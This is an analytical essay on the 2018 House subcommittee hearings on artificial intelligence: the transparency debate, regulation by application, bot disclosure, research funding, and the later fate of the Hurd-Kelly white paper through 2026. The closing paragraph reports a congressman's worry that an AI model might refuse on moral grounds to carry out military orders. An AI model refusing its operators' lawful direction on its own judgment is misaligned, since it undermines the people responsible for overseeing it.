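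Etzioni answered by asking the members whether they would choose, for themselves or their children, a highly transparent diagnostic system that is 80 percent accurate or a less transparent one that is 99 percent accurate. He concluded that Congress should let people come to prefer transparent algorithms rather than legislate transparency.

Most parents would surely choose the 99 percent, but Etzioni made up the numbers and chose a gap so large that the answer was obvious. His example also doesn't challenge most of Isbell's definition, because a company can tell people what data it used without making its system less accurate. Parents would need that information to know whether the 99 percent applied to their child, since a system trained on data from men may be much less accurate for a daughter.

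The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argued that the trade-off usually doesn't exist. She was writing mainly about tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of convictions, for which she said simple models often do as well as complicated ones. Her best example was a short list of rules for the Broward defendants. It predicted a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check it by hand.

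Later evidence supports her view for data in tables. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven commonly used machine-learning models with seven that add up a separate contribution from each factor, so a person can see each factor's effect. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 68,500 runs on 20 datasets.

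Interpretable models are harder to build for images, sound and language, because such data does not come in labeled columns and the networks that handle it best have millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Rudin thought researchers could build interpretable networks for images too, but nobody has an interpretable equivalent of a large language model. Etzioni's dilemma can therefore be real for a system that reads scans, but it looks mostly false for the loans, benefits and bail decisions that Kelly had raised.

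Isbell later became more cautious about transparency. In his 2022 testimony, he still called the idea straightforward, but said the algorithms were too complex for people to inspect without special tools and that a more transparent system is easier to hack or copy.

When Etzioni argued against transparency laws, he borrowed the phrase "light touch" from Khosrowshahi's spoken statement. In its written submissions, though, Intel was closer to Isbell. Khosrowshahi (2018), in *Testimony of Dr Amir Khosrowshahi*, wrote that AI "should not exist in 'black boxes'", especially as people begin to rely on it for criminal sentencing, insurance and hiring. He asked the government only to consider which uses need explanations, but in the policy paper attached to his statement, Intel wrote that governments "should determine" this. Intel also acknowledged there that it may be impossible to work out how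 some algorithms reached a result.

Congress could require explanations from AI used in sentencing but not from spam filters. This is a sensible middle position, and it would have been worth stating at the hearing. Etzioni could hardly have objected in principle, because he wanted to regulate AI by its uses.

### Rules for applications

Etzioni opposed regulating AI as a field because it changes quickly and nobody can say exactly what belongs to it. "Where does software stop and AI begin?" he asked. He wanted rules for particular applications instead. He supported federal rules for self-driving cars because state and city rules were becoming a confusing patchwork. He also wanted rules for toys, since a Barbie doll with a chip in it might pass on what a child had told it. He opposed regulating research, partly because he feared the United States would fall behind other countries.

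He also proposed five principles, most of them from an article he had written for *The New York Times* in 2017:

- Every AI system should have an off switch that nobody can disable.
- People should remain responsible for what their AI does. The owner of an AI car that hits another car cannot blame the car.
- An AI system should disclose that it is one.
- It should not reveal private information without approval. The maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner had considered selling the maps that its robots make of people's homes.
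- It should not worsen the bias in its data.

The principles fit awkwardly with the rest of his argument. An off switch for every AI system and a duty to disclose are both rules for AI as a field. Regulators would have to decide where software stops and AI begins, which he had just said was very hard. Application-based rules have also become harder to write since 2018, because one general-purpose model now has many uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates by use, but it has separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

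### "AI inside"

Lynch asked how regulation could protect Americans' private information. Etzioni first suggested that bots should state that they are AI, saying, "We had Intel inside. We should have AI inside." This suggestion was more about honesty than privacy.

Khosrowshahi offered "a slightly dissenting view" on labeling AI. California requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that may cause cancer, and he said every building would soon have signs about coffee and asparagus, which told people nothing. He thought labels on AI might become equally uninformative. He preferred laws based on principles to laws that mandated particular technology. He also said the industry was regulating itself, though he acknowledged that some problems might need legislation.

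Khosrowshahi had a point about labels on products. If every phone, car and vacuum cleaner contains AI, a sticker that says so is useless. But telling people that they are talking to a bot gives them information they may badly want, at the moment they need it. Khosrowshahi also asked whether people would prefer a labeled product that worked worse or an unlabeled one that worked better. This borrows Etzioni's dilemma but makes little sense here, because a label does not make a product work worse.

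Lawmakers have mostly sided with Etzioni on bots. Seven months after the hearing, California banned the use of undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. Since January 2026, the state has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled. The EU's AI Act has a broader rule that takes effect in August 2026 and requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. That exception partly addresses Khosrowshahi's objection.

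The fight over the patchwork of state laws is now much bigger than it was over self-driving cars. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The ban would not have created the federal rules that Etzioni wanted in place of state ones, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or the courts override them, and the dispute has continued through 2026.

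### Data or AI?

Talk of labels did little to reassure Lynch. He cited the Equifax breach, which had exposed the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of about 150 million Americans because, in his view, "one company was very lazy". Hackers had also stolen the records of people who had applied for high-level security clearances. He feared that AI systems full of personal data would make the next theft far worse.

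Isbell answered that AI was "a secondary problem" and that the primary problem was people sharing data all the time. Everyone in the room had a phone that contacted the wireless networks it passed. Each phone had a unique ID, from which he could identify the owner "with very little effort". He had built a system 10 or 15 years earlier that watched people use a remote control for one weekend and could then predict which button they would press. Removing names from such data does not hide much. He admitted that he had no solution.

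Lynch accepted only part of the correction. He said AI adds the ability to put the data together and give it a purpose, and he worried about people "weaponizing that raw data".

The Equifax breach fits Isbell's account better, since the thieves didn't need AI to take the records. Etzioni had already told Connolly that several human errors led to the breach, and that companies needed stronger incentives to be careful. But Isbell's remote control example supports Lynch better. Data from a weekend of button presses is harmless until a model finds habits in it, and rules about who may collect data would not by themselves limit what a company can infer from data it already has.

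## What did the witnesses ask of government, and what came of it?

The witnesses disagreed about rules, but all four wanted the government to pay for more research. When Kelly asked how much, nobody answered until Etzioni pointed out "the few seconds of silence" and said that none of them was a budget expert, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. He suggested "much more than China", though he did not know what China spent. The National Science Foundation's total budget, for all fields of science, was about $7.5 billion. Khosrowshahi thought the foundation received something "on the order of billions", and said that going from $3 billion to $6 billion would be "hugely effective".

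### Money, data and pilots

They were clearer about what the money should buy. Khosrowshahi suggested quantum computing, low-power computing and silicon photonics (chips that move data with light), and said innovation in hardware "is what Intel does". Buck, who managed an NVIDIA business that brought in over $2 billion a year, expected industry to design better neural networks without government help, so he wanted public money for research on bias, climate simulation and drug discovery. But in *NVIDIA Testimony*, Buck (2018) also asked for faster supercomputers, just after mentioning that America's fastest ran on 18,000 NVIDIA processors.

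The academics asked for research money too. Isbell's university received federal grants, so he also had a stake, but he did not push a favorite project very hard. He named long-lived AI but told Hurd to trust the NSF, which already collects ideas from a large community of researchers. Etzioni, whose institute Paul Allen funded, probably had the least to gain. The case for more research therefore didn't depend on the chip makers, although no witness was there to argue for spending the money on something else.

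Intel and NVIDIA supported the OPEN Government Data Act, a bill to make all non-sensitive federal data freely available, which the House had passed in November 2017. Buck's written statement added that much of the data needed careful sorting before anyone could use it, and that this would cost money. When Hurd asked which datasets the witnesses wanted, Isbell said, "All of them." Khosrowshahi suggested starting with weather data, which contains nothing private, and Buck wanted health data despite its sensitivity.

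Etzioni asked for open access to articles and data from taxpayer-funded research, which journals often keep behind paywalls. His written statement describes Semantic Scholar, a tool his institute was building to extract facts from scientific papers. Open access would have helped the institute at least as directly as open data would have helped Intel.

Buck recommended that agencies adopt AI through small pilot projects with well-established methods. His example was the Pentagon's Project Maven (the transcript has "Project Maiden"), which used AI to examine surveillance video so that airmen did not have to stare at screens for eight hours a day. The project was more controversial than he made it sound. Within two months of the hearing, thousands of Google employees had protested the company's work on it, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

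Isbell thought the difficulty depended on the task. He said face recognition was easy to install and didn't worry him, even though MIT's software had failed on his own face. He worried about systems that share decisions with someone such as an intelligence analyst, because the analyst has to teach the system the job and people are "terrible at telling you what it is that they do". Etzioni suggested asking agencies for results instead of requiring them to use AI.

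### Teachers, immigrants and jobs

Isbell made the most detailed request, for computing education. He wrote in his statement that 29,000 of Georgia's roughly 519,000 high school students were taking a computing course of any kind. The state had 93 certified computing teachers in 2017, and another 400 to 500 people taught the subject without certification. He told Kelly that the right amount to spend was ten times whatever she came up with, and that even this would not produce enough teachers in time. He wanted online courses that would let one expert reach 10,000 students, with a local teacher in the room to help. The shortage he described was real, though Georgia Tech stood to benefit from his proposal because it already had 6,365 students in an online master's program.

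Etzioni added that teachers needed training. His children had gone to expensive private schools in Seattle where the "tech" class taught PowerPoint features because the teacher could not program.

The witnesses offered Kelly much less on diversity, and none of them proposed a federal program for it. Khosrowshahi told her about Intel's hiring requirements, Etzioni said that teaching children to program early would help, and Buck said that anyone could rent an AI supercomputer for as little as $3. Etzioni also asked the country to keep welcoming immigrants. His institute's 80 staff came from all over the world, including Iran, Israel and India. Kelly replied that foreign enrollment had fallen sharply at the college where she was a trustee.

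Only Khosrowshahi asked for help with job losses. He supported the AI JOBS Act, which would have required the Labor Department to study which jobs AI threatened. The bill would have done little for Intel's sales, and it would not have helped displaced workers until someone acted on the study. Isbell expected AI to replace many of the country's three million truck and taxi drivers and three million cashiers, but he did not mention the bill.

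### The white paper

Hurd and Kelly released *Rise of the Machines* on September 25, 2018. They organized it around four problems.

| Problem | What Hurd and Kelly recommended |
|---|---|
| Workforce | Agencies at all levels should work with employers, unions and educators on retraining. The federal government should invest in AI skills for its own staff. |
| Privacy | Federal agencies should work out which privacy laws already cover AI, and update their regulations where necessary. |
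| Bias | Agencies that use AI for consequential decisions about people should ensure that the algorithms are "accountable and inspectable". |
| Malicious use | The government should consider how people could use AI to cause harm, and prepare for it. |

They mainly recommended a steady increase in federal research spending but gave no amount, so Kelly's question from February remained unanswered. They also urged the Senate to pass the OPEN Government Data Act and called for a "Grand Challenge", a prize contest like those DARPA had held for self-driving cars. No car finished the first of those contests, and the best traveled 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, five cars completed a 132-mile course.

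Hurd and Kelly wanted the government to start with existing law when regulating AI and change it only where AI created a risk that the law did not cover. They wanted a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products to come before any new rules, and they thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could play a key part in developing it.

Isbell had the clearest influence on the paper. Its longest quotation from a witness is his passage on transparency, which Hurd and Kelly took from his written statement, restoring a missing "be" and changing "algorithm" to "system". They used his word "inspectable" in their recommendation, but applied it only to public agencies and dropped his demand for explanations. They did not propose a law requiring transparency, which Etzioni had opposed.

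Hurd and Kelly used Etzioni's answer to Massie, about systems that can work across many tasks, to explain that general AI was still undeveloped. In the privacy section, they cited him again, along with Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, for the view that rules should fit particular applications.

Hurd and Kelly support their argument for research money partly by quoting two witnesses, though they could also have quoted Isbell. They call the two only a "witness" and "another witness", so a reader who skips the footnotes would not know that they are Buck of NVIDIA and Khosrowshahi of Intel, who both worked for chip makers. The same two are the only sources for the statement that "several witnesses" favored open data.

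Much of the rest came from the later hearings. Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher who testified at Part III, gave the main account of privacy. He distinguished theft by hackers, misuse by the people who hold the data, and "secondary use", which means collecting data for one purpose and using it for another. He wanted companies to build stronger safeguards into their systems. Hurd and Kelly also cited him on job losses and cybersecurity. The section on malicious use relies heavily on a report that OpenAI, another Part III participant, helped write.

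### What they left out

Hurd and Kelly adopted neither Etzioni's off switch nor his rule that AI systems should disclose what they are. Their omission of the disclosure rule is harder to understand, because they warned about Russian disinformation and about fake videos of people saying things they never said. The rule would not have stopped Russia, as Etzioni half admitted when he told Lynch it would work for "at least the homegrown" bots, but Hurd and Kelly could still have discussed it.

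They also left out immigration, the AI JOBS Act and the shortage of computing teachers. More surprisingly, they did not mention diversity in the AI workforce, to which Kelly had devoted much of her opening statement in February. The workforce section is about automation and retraining. The paper doesn't explain these omissions, but as a joint report by a Republican and a Democrat, it could include only what both would sign.

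### Reception and the China forecast

The paper got little attention outside the trade press, and most of the coverage only summarized it. Federal Times' *Members of Congress look to make AI a priority* (2018) described its call for more federal involvement. MeriTalk's *New Congressional Report on AI Urges More Federal Engagement* pointed out that the witnesses had given conflicting advice on privacy, with Buchanan asking for stricter safeguards and others for rules tailored to each application. Hurd and Kelly had avoided choosing between these approaches by telling agencies to review existing laws.

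In its press release *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the House Oversight Committee promised "concrete recommendations" on all four problems, but a recommendation to "consider" how people might misuse AI is hardly concrete. Hurd and Kelly also summarized the ProPublica investigation inaccurately, implying that the black defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk did not reoffend, when about 60 percent of them did.

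Their most consequential mistake was to say that a chart they printed from the National Science Board (2018), which helps to run the NSF, showed China's "rapidly growing investment in AI". The chart shows spending on all research and development. The board had based its forecast that China would take the lead in 2018 on straight-line projections of both countries' past figures.

One outlet, The Next Web, repeated the error in its headline *China will outspend US on AI research by end of 2018* (2018). The article was the most opinionated response to the paper, but it directed its criticism at the Trump administration, which it said "borders on Luddite", and treated Hurd and Kelly as allies.

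The forecast was wrong even for research as a whole. Hourihan's *It's Official* reports that China did not pass the United States in research spending until 2024, when China spent $1.03 trillion and the United States spent $1.01 trillion. Even that ranking depends on how one converts yuan into dollars.

The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, prefers to compare spending by what the money buys in each country. China spent 102 percent of the American total using the OECD's 2024 price estimate, 90 to 95 percent using its 2020 estimate, and about half at market exchange rates.

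### What became law

The OPEN Government Data Act is the white paper's clearest success, at least formally. The Senate passed it in December 2018 as part of a larger bill on the use of evidence in government, and President Trump signed it on January 14, 2019. Hurd and Kelly deserve little credit, because House Speaker Paul Ryan had sponsored the larger bill and the House had approved it three months before the first hearing. Hurd and Kelly had also asked the administration to carry out the law "as quickly as possible", but the White House budget office didn't issue its main guidance on open data until January 2025, six years later.

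The AI JOBS Act never left committee. Its sponsor, the Florida Democrat Darren Soto, introduced it again in 2019 with the same result. Congress did order a similar study in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the National Academies published it in November 2024.

That act was the most important AI law of the period. It set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, authorized more than $6 billion over five years, and required NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, which was published in January 2023. The framework is close to the standard Hurd and Kelly wanted, but it is voluntary. Several states passed AI laws without waiting for general agreement on how to measure safety.

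The National AI Initiative Act resembles the white paper, but it came from the House science committee, whose leaders introduced it in March 2020. Hurd and Kelly worked with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, on their own follow-up, a resolution on the principles for a national AI strategy. The House adopted the resolution by voice vote on December 8, 2020, the same day it passed the defense bill that contained the act. The resolution, which had no legal force, is the only later measure that clearly grew out of the hearings.

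In December 2024, a House task force on AI recommended "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework" and a light touch, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Hurd, Kelly and Etzioni had argued for a similar approach, but so had many other people by then.

### Research spending

In 2020 the think tank attached specific figures to the request for research money. With the Center for a New American Security, and in consultation with Hurd and Kelly, it recommended doubling federal AI research spending immediately and raising it to $25 billion by fiscal 2025, ExecutiveGov reported.

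Spending rose, but not nearly that much. Agencies outside defense budgeted about $560 million for AI research in fiscal 2018 and about $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index. Defense research would raise both figures, but much of it is hard to count.

The broader increase in research funding that Hurd and Kelly wanted was not steady. The NSF's budget was about $7.8 billion in fiscal 2018 and $9.9 billion in 2023. For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget to $3.9 billion while protecting AI research, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. Across all agencies, the government's research budget fell by 7.9 percent after inflation in 2025, according to the OECD.

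DARPA did hold another grand challenge, a two-year contest for AI that finds and repairs flaws in software. A team led by Georgia Tech won the $4 million first prize in August 2025. DARPA had run such contests since 2004, so it probably would have held this one without the subcommittee's suggestion.

### Agencies, schools and visas

Hurd had promised a question about AI for the sixth FITARA scorecard, but the scorecard came out in May 2018 without a grade for AI. Later versions added cybersecurity and cloud computing, but not AI.

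In December 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office compared the lists of 11 agencies and found 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their chatbots to agencies for $1. Agencies adopted AI, as Buck had asked, but the main reason was surely that much better products had become available.

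The recommendation on inspectable algorithms had a more complicated history. In March 2024 the Biden administration required agencies to assess and test AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025 but kept a version of them for "high-impact" uses, including human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. Neither set of rules covers state courts, so neither would have helped the defendants COMPAS scored in Florida and Wisconsin.

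Isbell's warning about schools has largely proved correct. By 2024, about 60 percent of public high schools offered a basic computer science course, up from 35 percent in 2018, according to the education group Code.org. But only about 6 percent of students were taking one, roughly the share Isbell had reported for Georgia. An executive order in April 2025 required the Education Department to favor teacher training in AI when it awards grants.

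Federal policy on diversity and immigration went against what witnesses had asked for. President Trump ordered agencies to end their diversity programs in January 2025, and in September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers.

### The subcommittee after 2018

Connolly's Government Operations subcommittee took over the work in January 2019. Hurd did not run for reelection in 2020. He joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and left in 2023 to run for president.

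When Republicans regained the House in 2023, they created the House Oversight Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, chaired by Nancy Mace of South Carolina. It now has most of the old panel's responsibilities. In September 2023 it held a hearing titled *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, and the witnesses included the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security. Hurd had promised to ask nearly the same question five years earlier. Mace's panel held another AI hearing, *Shaping Tomorrow*, on September 17, 2025.

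By April 2026, members of the Oversight Committee had different concerns, including military uses of AI. At a subcommittee roundtable covered by Carrier Management (2026), John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was concerned about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran.
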